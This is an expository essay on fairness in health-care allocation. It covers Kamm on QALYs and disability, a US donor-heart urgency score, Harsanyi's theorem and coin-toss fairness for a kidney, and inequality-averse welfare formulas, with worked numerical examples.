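In 2009, Nord, Daniels and Kamlet replied that someone can want a cure for a condition and still refuse, when their own life is at stake, to let a person without the condition be saved instead. Kamm thinks the patient is the wrong person to ask. A patient may keep a medicine that will save one of their legs even if somebody else needs it to save two, but an official distributing a public supply should give it to the person who would otherwise lose both. We need to know how an impartial official should choose between the patients.

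Kamm answers that a fact can matter to one decision and be irrelevant to another. A paralysed finger is worth curing, but if two people have pneumonia and the official can save only one, the fact that one has a paralysed finger should not affect the choice. Kamm does allow a large difference in length of life to count, such as twenty years after surgery against two, even when a disability causes the difference.

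In another of Kamm's cases, two people with paraplegia need the same scarce heart medicine, which would also cure one of them of paraplegia. Kamm thinks it might be right to choose that person, but denies that this would justify choosing someone who never had paraplegia over someone who will keep it. If a year with paraplegia counted as half a QALY and each patient would live ten years, both cases would be a choice between 10 QALYs and 5, so a formula whose only input is QALYs gained would give the same answer in each. A modeller who agreed with Kamm would have to record which improvements the treatment causes and which conditions the patients have anyway. Singer could fairly ask why that should matter so much, since the patients' lives afterwards would go equally well in both cases.

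Singer's case also depends on treating trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one life. Kamm illustrates the problem with a damaged ankle that makes each year of life 95% as good. Curing 21 such ankles for ten years yields 10.5 QALYs, more than the 10 from saving one person's life for ten years, so the ankles would come first. Someone who gives up six months of life for a sound ankle gets the benefit of that trade, whereas a person left to die so that 21 others can have sound ankles gets nothing from it.

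### Urgency in a score for donor hearts

Urgency is how likely someone is to suffer serious harm without help, and how soon. The United States allocates donor hearts largely by urgency, sorting adult patients into six statuses. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) points out that status is a proxy for urgency, since it depends heavily on which devices doctors use to support the heart. A doctor can move a patient up the list by choosing a more intensive device. In *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024) called the system susceptible to manipulation and proposed a risk score to improve on it.

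Doctors can also request a higher status as an exception, and review boards turn down fewer than 5% of requests. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, assessed these patients with an early version of the score, which runs up to 50 points. In the top status, 33% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the standard criteria. But in statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions generally scored higher than the rest, so some exceptions correct a status that understates the patient's risk.

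In October 2026, Grace Lyden and colleagues published a new version, the US Candidate Risk Score, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. It estimates the risk that a patient who gets no transplant will die or become too ill to stay on the list within six weeks. UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts* lists the inputs: albumin, bilirubin, sodium, a measure of kidney function, BNP (a blood marker of heart failure), and four types of supporting device. Because devices still count towards the score, doctors may keep some influence over it.

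This risk is hard to estimate because the sickest patients tend to get hearts, and nobody can observe what would have happened to them without a transplant. In *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, Lyden, White and Parker adjusted for this in an earlier version by giving more statistical weight to patients who remained under observation when similar patients had left for a transplant.

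The new score ranks a patient who will die or deteriorate within six weeks as more urgent than one who will not about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the six statuses, counting ties as half. HealthDay (2026) reports that when the researchers used the score to reorder the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts, 67% of the patients who had actually received a heart moved down the order. Among patients at the top of the list, the six-week death rate without a transplant rose from 11.2% to 15.7%, and UA.News adds that it would have been 23.0% with a single national ranking. The designers want a higher rate because it means that the first offer goes to a sicker patient. But the researchers did not estimate how many deaths the new order would prevent, or how long the recipients would live.

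Bunnik notes that treating the sickest first assumes the others can wait. When they can, the policy may save more lives, so someone who cares only about the number of lives saved could support it. If we add to the test pair for urgency that no other heart will arrive, the policy loses this advantage. Anyone who then sees no reason to favour the patient who would die next week values urgency only as a way of saving more people. Treating the sickest first can also fail to save more people if the sickest patients do badly after surgery. *Development of a risk score predicting survival after adult heart transplantation* (2025) therefore offers a separate score meant to help avoid futile transplants.

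Urgency does not cover fair access either. Patients with blood type O receive hearts at a lower rate than others, and very large patients may wait longer for a heart that is big enough. Fatma and colleagues want a future system to give these patients separate points, because a more accurate estimate of their risk of death would not remove the disadvantage.

Urgency and priority to the worse off can also favour different patients. Suppose one heart could go to a 70-year-old who will probably die within two weeks without it, or to a 25-year-old who would probably live for another year without it. Either would gain ten years from the transplant, and no other heart will become available. Urgency favours the 70-year-old, but priority to the worse off, measured over whole lives, favours the 25-year-old, who would otherwise die at about 26. Broome's theory can't settle the case until someone decides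 what the patients have a claim to. If they have a claim to a reasonably long life, the younger patient's claim is much stronger, but Piller notes that if they have a claim to treatment when ill, age makes no difference. The new risk score has no separate input for age, and if its estimates matched these prognoses, it would rank the 70-year-old first.

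## Whether a utility function can hold fairness at all

A modeller can give severely ill patients priority by recording how ill each patient is and letting the score depend on it. Fair chances are harder to include, because a patient who lost a fair draw may end up in the same condition as one whom an official passed over. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to prevent the score from reflecting this difference.

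### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* and concerns how society should rank policies with uncertain results, given how the people affected rank them. In its usual modern form it has three premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences, meaning the ranking an impartial planner would use, satisfy them too.
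- If everyone is indifferent between two policies, so is society. If nobody prefers policy B to policy A and somebody prefers A, society prefers A. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$U_{\text{society}}(A)=w_1U_1(A)+w_2U_2(A)+\dots+w_nU_n(A)$$

where every weight w is above zero. McCarthy adds a premise of impartiality, that swapping two people's positions makes an outcome no better or worse. If we can also compare how well off different people are, the weights become equal and society simply adds.

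The proof starts from the Pareto principle. Society must be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, so its score for an option can depend only on the individual utilities. Suppose policy A gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, and policy B gives them 0 and 4. A coin toss between the policies gives each person an expected utility of 2. Society's preferences must also follow expected utility theory, so its score for the toss must lie halfway between its scores for A and B. Multiplying the two utilities fails this test, because A and B would each score 0 and the toss would score 4 instead of 0. The same argument applies to any two policies and any odds, so society's score must be linear in the individual utilities. This makes it a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

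The result is striking because none of its premises involves adding up people's utilities. Broome (1990) calls it the Utilitarian Theorem in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, though the economist Amartya Sen and others deny that its utilities measure well-being.

Broome explains that the premises conflict when people disagree about the probabilities, because no social ranking can then both fit expected utility theory and respect the Pareto principle. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the same limit: Harsanyi's theorems hold under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where they aren't. A health service faces this problem when its patients disagree about the dangers of surgery. But the theorem also has problems when everyone agrees about the odds, as with a fair coin.

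### One kidney and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one kidney. Ann and Bob need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can toss a coin or give the kidney to Ann. If an outcome scores 1 when either of them gets the kidney, both options have an expected score of 1.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney (1) | Bob gets the kidney (1) | 1 |
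| Choose Ann | Ann gets the kidney (1) | Ann gets the kidney (1) | 1 |

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's article, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) used an example of this kind to argue that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Expected utility theory rules this out because of a principle called state dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty turns out. The planner is indifferent between Ann and Bob getting the kidney, so the two options are equally good whether the coin lands heads or tails. By state dominance, they are equally good overall.

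Giving more weight to the worse off doesn't fix this. If we add the square roots of the patients' utilities, every cell in the table still scores √1 + √0 = 1. Making the planner more cautious about risk doesn't help either. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) shows that the toss cannot rank higher under any theory that scores each outcome without regard to the chances people had and then combines the scores.

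Indifference at least permits a coin toss. But if organising the toss delayed surgery and cut the chance of success from 90% to 89.9%, then under the model, it would be better to give the kidney to Ann without one.

### Harsanyi's defence

Harsanyi thought that indifference was the right answer. His *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) treats a close relative of state dominance as a requirement of rationality for serious policy decisions. *Randomization and Fairness*, a set of lecture slides by Segal, presents the argument that a lottery does not produce an equal allocation, because one patient still ends up with the kidney and the other without it. That is true, but Diamond never claimed otherwise. The disagreement is over whether anything besides the final allocation matters.

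Some of the appeal of lotteries fits Harsanyi's view. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote the judge at his trial, who held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, both to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and to guard against "partiality and oppression". Harsanyi could accept the worry about partiality. A hospital that always draws lots will probably have fewer corrupt officials, and a utility function can count that as a better result, but it has no way to count equal footing.

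Harsanyi also argued that even if randomness were fair, we already have enough of it. Accidents of birth and life history largely determine who becomes ill, and he asked why an official's lottery should be any fairer than nature's. Hardly anyone thinks it would be fairer to reshuffle people's talents at random through genetic engineering.

Epstein and Segal reply that a draw is an improvement only when society is indifferent between the options. If nature's draw has already given everyone a fair chance, people no longer have equal claims, and a second draw adds nothing. They then describe a case in which transplants are free of risk and cost, and someone's organ fails. Society could leave the patient with the failed organ, or pick a person at random and force them to swap organs with the patient. The sum of utilities is the same either way, so a utilitarian should be indifferent, but most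 of us would find the swap outrageous.

That seems a good reply, though it leaves open when nature's lottery counts. Suppose an army must conscript one of two people who differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule that always drafts the green-eyed person also leaves the choice to chance, if we consider it from before they were born. Epstein and Segal say a fresh draw is better if society is indifferent about which of them to draft, but their axioms do not determine whether society should be indifferent. A hospital would likewise have to decide whether Bob's bad luck before he reached the waiting list should affect who gets the kidney.

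### Giving up state dominance for society

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility theory for individuals and drop part of it for society. In place of the independence condition they put two demands. One contradicts independence: if society is indifferent between two options but some people prefer one and some the other, a fair toss between them is better than either. The other is weaker than independence: if society is indifferent between two options and the coin is weighted, it doesn't matter which option it favours. Together with the Pareto principle and continuity, these demands imply that society's score is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people with expected utilities u₁ and u₂, one example is

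$$W=a\,(u_1^2+u_2^2)+2u_1u_2$$

with a between 0 and 1. When a equals 1, W is the square of the total and ranks options just as Harsanyi's sum does. Lower values penalise a spread between people's expected utilities. Take a = 0.8. Choosing Ann gives expected utilities of 1 and 0, so W is 0.8. A fair toss gives 0.5 each, so W is 0.9. A coin weighted two to one scores about 0.89, whichever patient it favours.

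The function fits Diamond's judgement because it is ex ante, meaning it scores the patients' prospects instead of their final conditions. But when the coin lands in Ann's favour, the hospital can again either give Ann the kidney or toss for it. If a toss was better than choosing Ann the first time, then by the same reasoning the hospital should toss again, and keep tossing while both patients wait.

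Epstein and Segal answer that Bob has by then had a fair chance, so the two claims are no longer equal. To build this into the function, they change its weights after each draw. In their example, society divides one indivisible unit of health and two units of money between two people. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both units together are worth 3. Society's score is the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7 and makes the product 49.

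If person 1 wins the health and society applies the original formula again, it will abandon the plan and give person 2 all the money, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. The updated formula in this case is u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which scores keeping to the plan at 172 and abandoning it at 156. The winner gets extra weight because they would have done badly had the coin landed the other way.

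This solves the problem of endless tossing, but the modeller has to keep track of what would have happened in draws that are already over. It is also not obvious that the updated answer is fairer. Person 2 has just lost something worth 10, and might reasonably say that having had a chance of it is a poor reason to refuse them the money.

### Treating a chance as a good

Bradley and Stefánsson also give up state dominance, but they let individuals depart from expected utility theory as well. Their main result gives the conditions under which Diamond's judgement is correct, if society respects everyone's ranking of their own prospects. It compares a gamble's certainty equivalent with a distribution's equally distributed equivalent. The first is the sure amount that would be just as good as the gamble for the person facing it. The second is the amount that, if everyone had it, would be just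 as good for society as the distribution.

Suppose a planner can either give 100 dollars to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. If a 50% chance of 100 dollars is as good for each of them as 50 dollars for certain, the toss is as good as giving them 50 dollars each. A planner who dislikes inequality might think that 100 dollars for Ann and nothing for Bob is only as good as 45 dollars each, so they would toss the coin. But if Ann and Bob dislike risk so much that that chance is worth only 40 dollars to each, the same planner should give Ann the money.

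So the toss is better exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the individuals are to risk. If the two aversions are equal, the options are equally good, as they are for Harsanyi. If Ann and Bob differ in their attitudes to risk, the toss is sure to be better only when the planner's figure is below both of their certainty equivalents.

This is awkward for some popular theories of risk. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person can give a probability less weight than its actual value. Suppose each patient weights a chance by its square, so that a 50% chance of the kidney counts as a quarter of a kidney. The toss then provides 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half as much total good as giving the kidney to Ann. A planner would need a strong aversion to inequality to prefer the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson say the assumptions needed to guarantee that preference seem ad hoc, and it does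 seem strange that Bob's complaint should lose its force because kidney patients happen to dislike gambling.

Their own proposal, chance-sensitive utility theory, treats a chance of a good as valuable in itself. Like money, chances can have diminishing marginal value, so that raising someone's chance from zero to a half adds more value than raising it from a half to one. If the value of a chance is the square root of its probability, for example, an even chance of the kidney is worth about 0.71. Two such chances are worth about 1.41 together, while giving the kidney to Ann outright is worth 1. Even a planner who only adds up people's good would then toss the coin.

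They support this with evidence from outside ethics. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones. Suppose one urn is half red and half black, and another is either all red or all black with equal probability. A bet on red from the first urn has a chance of 0.5, which is worth about 0.71 on the square-root scale. With the second urn, the chance is either 1 or 0, which is worth only 0.5 on average. Someone who values chances this way will prefer the known odds.

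But that is evidence about what people prefer, and it doesn't show that Bob benefited from having a chance at something he didn't get. Bradley and Stefánsson contend that having a chance is good for a person whether or not they want it, but readers who don't already share that intuition may find little to persuade them.

The proposal can also assign chances too freely. Suppose a single dose of a drug could either save Ann's life or cure someone else's sore throat, and curing the sore throat is worth a hundredth as much as saving Ann. With square roots, the best lottery gives the person with the sore throat about one chance in 10,000. Kamm and Hooker deny that fairness requires any chance at all in such cases. A curve that is less steep near zero would avoid this result, but the modeller would then be choosing the curve to fit a prior view about who deserves a chance.

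Bradley and Stefánsson also accept the surprising consequence that, if chances are worth more to some people than to others, a planner who maximises total good may have to weight the coin, sometimes in favour of people who enjoy risk. They suggest treating everyone alike in practice, because planners rarely know enough about people's attitudes and because a weighted coin would reward people for becoming less cautious. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is that a weighted coin would be unfair to the more anxious patient.

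### Describing the outcome differently

Broome keeps state dominance but changes the entries in the table. If it matters that Bob had a fair chance, then losing without one is a different outcome from losing with one, and a worse one. Suppose the unfairness lowers the score by 0.1.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney, Bob loses after a fair chance (1) | Bob gets the kidney, Ann loses after a fair chance (1) | 1 |
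| Choose Ann | Ann gets the kidney, Bob loses without a fair chance (0.9) | Ann gets the kidney, Bob loses without a fair chance (0.9) | 0.9 |

The toss now has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so by state dominance it is the better choice. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* leaves open whether to take this approach or give up state dominance, since a modeller can record the patients' chances either way.

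The modeller still has to decide whose loss the 0.1 is. If being passed over unfairly is bad for Bob, it lowers Bob's utility and Harsanyi's sum can stay as it is. This fits Broome's theory of claims, on which unfairness is done to a particular person. If the unfairness is bad but not bad for anyone, it conflicts with the Pareto principle. For example, an official choosing on a whim might be equally likely to favour either patient and decide slightly faster than a formal draw would, giving both patients slightly better prospects. By the Pareto principle, the whim is then better. Anyone who still prefers the draw has to say that arbitrary treatment harms the patients, or reject the principle.

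### Whether redescription makes the theory empty

The obvious worry about redescribing outcomes is that it can explain away too many violations of the axioms. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example of Sen's in which a guest picks the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but picks the smallest when the largest is not on offer. This violates the rule that someone who chooses an item from a menu should still choose it when other items are removed. The guest is being polite by never taking the largest slice available. If we describe the middle slice as "the second largest" on the first occasion and "the largest" on the second, it counts as a different option each time, and the violation disappears.

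But this would also excuse a guest with no such reason. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff has circular preferences, yet a defender can always say that getting Amsterdam when the alternative was Cardiff is a different outcome from getting Amsterdam when the alternative was Bangkok. If that is allowed, no pattern of choices can break the theory's rules.

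In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome replies that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners can justify caring whether a slice is the largest, but the mere fact that Cardiff was the alternative doesn't justify valuing Amsterdam any more or less. The traveller with circular preferences is therefore still irrational.

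I think this is the right kind of answer, but it takes away much of the theorem's power against Diamond.

 

Diamond thinks a fair chance is worth caring about and Harsanyi doesn't, so they will describe the outcomes differently, and both can then accept state dominance. We therefore have to settle whether a fair chance matters before the principle can apply to the kidney case. Anyone who agrees with Hume that no preference is irrational in itself also can't use the reply.

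Baccelli and Mongin argue that rules like Broome's don't address the main problem, which is that redescription often rescues a principle only by leaving it nothing to apply to. They want defenders to use the tools of decision theory to develop each redescription into a full theory, then check whether it still works. When they tried this on three well-known puzzles, redescription came close to succeeding for Ellsberg's, succeeded imperfectly for Sen's and failed for Allais's.

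A version of their test also works on Diamond's example, which was not among the three. Suppose the penalty for an unfair loss is still 0.1, and Ann would gain more from the kidney than Bob, 1 + d instead of 1. Choosing Ann scores 1 + d − 0.1, and tossing a coin scores 1 + d/2. Tossing therefore scores higher if d is below 0.2, and choosing Ann scores higher if d is above it. A planner who tossed when Ann stood to gain 30% more, but refused to toss when she stood to gain 10% more, could not be using this function. The redescribed theory rules out many patterns of choice once the modeller fixes the penalty and applies it to every case.

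The philosopher Schwarz also leans towards keeping the simple expected utility rule and constraining the utility function, but allows that revising the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

### Outcomes that cannot be freely combined

Another objection to the theorems is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires preferences over every mixture of outcomes, at any odds. Broome points out that some of these gambles are causally impossible. For example, the theory may require a preference about a bet that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin controls the weather.

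Redescribed outcomes make this problem worse. To score "Bob loses after an even chance" the way the traveller scored Bangkok, a planner would have to consider an option that leads to that outcome for certain. But if Bob is certain to lose, he does not have an even chance. The option contradicts itself, whereas we can at least imagine a coin that controls the weather.

One way out is Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, in which prospects keep their actual probabilities and nobody needs to imagine artificial gambles. It also doesn't require the independence condition. Bradley and Stefánsson build on Jeffrey's framework because it allows statements about chances to be among the things a person values.

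But this makes Harsanyi's theorem much harder to prove. Broome's proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that for any prospect and any person, there is another prospect that is just as good or bad for that person and neutral for everybody else. The second is that each person's utilities have no upper or lower limit. Broome gives counterexamples to show that the theorem can fail without assumptions of this sort.

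A modeller can still write a penalty of 0.1 into a program, but can no longer derive that number in the usual way, from preferences between gambles. A more practical method would be to ask planners how much more one patient must stand to gain than the other before they would choose that patient outright instead of tossing a coin. A hospital could face this choice, and an answer of 20% implies a penalty of 0.1.

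### Promises and rights

The same method can also represent moral concerns that have nothing to do with chances. Philosophers call this consequentialising, which means rewriting a moral rule that seems to be about actions as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the hospital has promised the kidney to Ann, and Bob would now benefit more from it. If the utility function subtracts 0.3 for a broken promise, keeping the promise has the higher utility unless Bob would gain at least 0.3 more than Ann.

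This works well enough for a single promise. But if every broken promise carries the same penalty, maximising utility also means breaking one promise to prevent two others from being broken, even when other people would break those two. The problem is clearer with rights. McCarthy describes deontology as the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences, such as killing one innocent person to prevent the killing of five. If each killing carries a penalty of 10, the total penalty is 10 for killing the one and 50 for refusing, so killing maximises utility. Raising the penalty to 1,000 per killing increases the difference from 40 to 4,000 and leaves the result unchanged.

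The function gives the deontologist's answer only if it penalises killings by the decision-maker more heavily than killings by others. Even that isn't enough if the agent could kill one person today to stop themselves from killing five next week, so the penalty must also depend on when the act takes place. The utility function then has to vary with both the agent and the time. Two officials who agree on all the facts and share a morality may rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, and there is no longer a single social ranking of the kind Harsanyi's theorem describes.

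Absolute rights are also difficult to encode in a utility function. If the penalty for violating a right is finite, a large enough benefit will always justify violating it. If the penalty is infinite, any probability of a violation outweighs every other consideration. Sending out an ambulance carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so a model with an infinite penalty for causing a death would never send one. An infinite penalty would also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

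## Choosing a formula for the distribution

To leave risk aside for now, we can assume that a health service knows exactly what each of its options would do. One programme would give two people healthy lifespans of 80 and 60 years, and another would give them 70 and 68. Under the second, one person has ten fewer years and the other has eight more, so the total falls by two years while the gap shrinks from twenty years to two. A utility function has to score both distributions, and the common formulas rank them differently.

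### The main options

The utilitarian formula adds the lifespans. If h₁ is the first person's healthy lifespan, h₂ the second's, and so on for n people, then

$$W=h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n$$

Adding up the years of life gives the first programme 140 and the second 138. Every year counts equally, no matter who lives it. The drawback is that distributions with the same total always tie, so lifespans of 100 and 40 count as no worse than two lifespans of 70.

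A prioritarian formula puts each lifespan through a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, before adding. The most common version comes from a 1970 article on income inequality by the economist Anthony Atkinson:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the degree of inequality aversion. At zero the formula is the plain sum, and at 0.5 it is twice the sum of the square roots. An extra year for someone at 60 counts (80/60)^ε times as much as an extra year for someone at 80, which is 1.33 times as much when ε is 1 and 1.78 times when ε is 2. With ε = 2 the first programme scores −0.02917 and the second −0.02899, so the second is better. The scores are negative, but only their order matters. A drawback of the formula is that somebody has to choose ε, but Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, count this flexibility as an advantage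 because a modeller can choose any degree of priority between none and nearly absolute.

When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so modellers use the natural logarithm of each lifespan instead. Adding logarithms ranks distributions in the same order as multiplying the lifespans together. Economists call the product the Nash formula, after John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems multiplies the parties' gains. The first programme scores slightly higher, at 80 × 60 = 4,800 against 70 × 68 = 4,760, because it makes one person's life 14.3% longer than the second programme does, while the second makes the other person's life only 13.3% longer than the first does. The product's weakness is that one person at zero makes the whole score zero, however everyone else does.

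A rank-weighted sum ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each position a fixed weight, with the largest weight for the worst off. For two people, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 correspond to the Gini index, a widely used measure of inequality. With these weights, the first programme scores 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65 and the second scores 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 70 = 68.5. This can look crude because the weights depend only on position. Under the second programme, the person at 68 gets three times the weight of the person at 70, although they are only two years apart. Atkinson's formula with ε = 2 would give an extra year for the person at 68 just 6% more weight than an extra year for the person at 70.

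Maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks distributions only by how the worst-off person fares. It ranks the second programme higher, at 68 against 60. It therefore also ranks lifespans of 80 and 60 no higher than 60 and 60. Leximin fixes this by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst off tie, and so on. But both rules rank 60.01 years for each person above 80 and 60, even though this takes almost twenty years from one life to add about four days to another. Leximin is also awkward to use in a decision model because, as Adler and Norheim point out, no numerical score can represent its ranking of distributions. A modeller therefore has nothing to average when the outcomes are uncertain.

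### The equally distributed equivalent

A score of −0.029 is hard to interpret or to compare with one of 4,800. The equally distributed equivalent converts both into years. It is the lifespan h* that would give the same score as the actual distribution if everyone had it.

Under Atkinson's formula, n people who all live to h* have a total score of n × h*^(1−ε)/(1−ε). Setting this equal to the actual score and cancelling the 1−ε underneath gives

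$$n\,(h^*)^{1-\varepsilon}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

Dividing by n and undoing the power then gives

$$h^*=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 2 and lifespans of 80 and 60 years, the average of 1/80 and 1/60 is 0.014583, and one divided by that is 68.57. A planner with this ε therefore considers the two lifespans as good as 68.57 years each. The mean lifespan is 70 years, which is 1.43 years more. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2016) interprets this difference as the average health per person that the planner would give up for complete equality. For lifespans of 70 and 68 years, the same planner would give up about five days per person.

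Every formula above except leximin has an equivalent of this kind.

| Formula | Equivalent of (80, 60) | Equivalent of (70, 68) | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ε = 0) | 70.00 | 69.00 | First |
| Product (ε = 1) | 69.28 | 68.99 | First |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 68.57 | 68.99 | Second |
| Rank weights of 3/4 and 1/4 | 65.00 | 68.50 | Second |
| Maximin | 60.00 | 68.00 | Second |

Somewhere between ε = 1 and ε = 2 the two programmes must tie. The break-even value solves

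$$80^{1-\varepsilon}+60^{1-\varepsilon}=70^{1-\varepsilon}+68^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Trial and error gives an ε of about 1.41. At that value, an extra year for someone at 60 counts 1.5 times as much as for someone at 80. A committee would probably find this ratio easier to argue about than ε itself.

### What the numbers measure

The answer also depends on what the modeller enters into the formula, sometimes more than on ε. Suppose both people are 50, and the modeller enters their remaining healthy years instead of their whole lifespans. The choice is then between (30, 10) and (20, 18). The second programme now has the higher product, 360 against 300, and the break-even ε falls from 1.41 to about 0.38.

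Sometimes no value of ε can make up for the difference between measuring lifetime health and measuring remaining health. Cookson, Norheim and Skarda (2021), in *Prioritarian Analysis in Health*, mention a 100-year-old with skin cancer, who may be extremely well off in lifetime health and extremely badly off in remaining health. Suppose this patient can expect two more healthy years and a 40-year-old patient can expect twenty, both have been healthy until now, and a treatment could give either of them one extra year. With ε = 1 applied to remaining years, the extra year counts about eight times as much for the 100-year-old. Applied to whole lives, of 102 and 60 years, it counts 1.7 times as much for the 40-year-old. A higher ε only increases both ratios. Cookson and colleagues favour the lifetime view, but they note that people in health policy use both, usually meaning current health by "severity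 of illness" and lifetime health by "health inequality".

Asaria and colleagues found something similar with real data on bowel cancer screening in England. The health service posts test kits to people at home, and people in poorer areas are less likely to return them. The service could send a simple reminder letter to everyone, or a more elaborate letter only to the poorest areas and the areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent. For a cohort of a million people, the letter to everyone produced about 1,000 more QALYs than the targeted letter, which left lifetime health more equal. Atkinson's formula ranked the targeted letter higher when ε was above about 8.

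That result assumed that health differences between rich and poor areas are unfair. The researchers also treated those differences as fair and removed them from the figures before applying the formula. The letter to everyone then ranked first even at ε = 30. A planner who cares strongly about inequality but regards the effects of deprivation as fair would therefore get the same recommendation as one who doesn't care about inequality at all.

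### Two break-even points for the screening choice

In the colon cancer example, giving everyone the cheaper test prevents 1,000 deaths, and giving half the population the better test prevents 1,100. Suppose the population is one million and the half that gets the better test is fixed in advance. A planner could apply Atkinson's formula either to each person's chance of being saved by the test or to each person's total chance of survival.

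Start with the chance of being saved. The cheaper test gives everyone 0.001, so its equivalent is 0.001. The better test gives half the population 0.0022 and the other half nothing. For ε below 1, its equivalent is

$$h^*=\left[\tfrac12(0.0022)^{1-\varepsilon}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}=0.0022\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

The programmes tie when this equals 0.001, so the power of one half must be 0.001/0.0022 = 0.4545. Taking logarithms,

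$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}=\frac{\ln 0.4545}{\ln 0.5}=1.1375$$

which gives ε ≈ 0.12. Above that very low value, the formula favours testing everyone. Once ε reaches 1, the people with no chance pull the equivalent down to zero, and the better test would lose even if it prevented every colon cancer death in its half of the population.

Now take total survival, and say that everyone has a 0.97 chance of surviving the period without screening. The cheaper test raises this to 0.971 for everyone. The better test raises it to 0.9722 for half the population and leaves the other half at 0.97, for a mean of 0.9711. When people's levels are this close together, a good approximation is

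$$h^*\approx\mu-\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

where μ is the mean and σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each half is 0.0011 from the mean, so the variance is 0.00000121. The better test has an advantage of 0.0001 in the mean, and it loses when the penalty for inequality is larger than that:

$$\varepsilon>\frac{2\times0.9711\times0.0001}{0.00000121}\approx160$$

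If we applied an ε of 160 to lifespans of 80 and 60 years, a year for the shorter-lived person would count about 10²⁰ times as much as a year for the longer-lived person, which is practically the same as maximin.

The figure of 160 also depends on the size of the population. If the same numbers of deaths were prevented among 100,000 people, each person's chances would change ten times as much and the break-even ε would fall to about 16. The figure of 0.12 would not change, because multiplying every chance by ten keeps the ratios between them the same.

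The theory behind the formula supports using total survival. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, study a version of prioritarianism that applies the concave function to each person's expected utility. In their simplest model, if everyone is equally rich and nobody values what they leave behind at death, expected utility is proportional to the total chance of being alive. Using total survival suits a rule about helping the worse off, because someone who can't get the better test still has a 97% chance of survival and is hardly worse off than their neighbours. A planner who scores the chance of being saved by the test must have a different concern, probably that people have equal claims to a public programme and half of them get nothing from it. That concern is reasonable, but it is closer to Broome's theory of claims than to priority for the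 worse off. Both calculations also assume that chances are what a planner should share out fairly, which is disputed too.

### Priority, equality and levelling down

Atkinson's formula with ε = 2 and the rank-weighted sum agree about the two lifespans, but they fit different moral views. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) separates these views with an example from Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy and one disabled child can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get treatment. Parfit puts the children's well-being at 25 and 9 in the suburb, and at 20 and 10 in the city. Someone might choose the city because it narrows the gap between the children, or because a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which would be just as true of an only child. Parfit compares the second view to breathing at high altitude,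 where people struggle for breath because they are high up and would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them.

The two views differ on whether making people more equal is in any way good when nobody gains. If half the people in a world were blind, blinding the rest would make everyone more equal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to call this an improvement in one respect, which many people find incredible. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. It doesn't apply to the priority view, which values only benefits to people.

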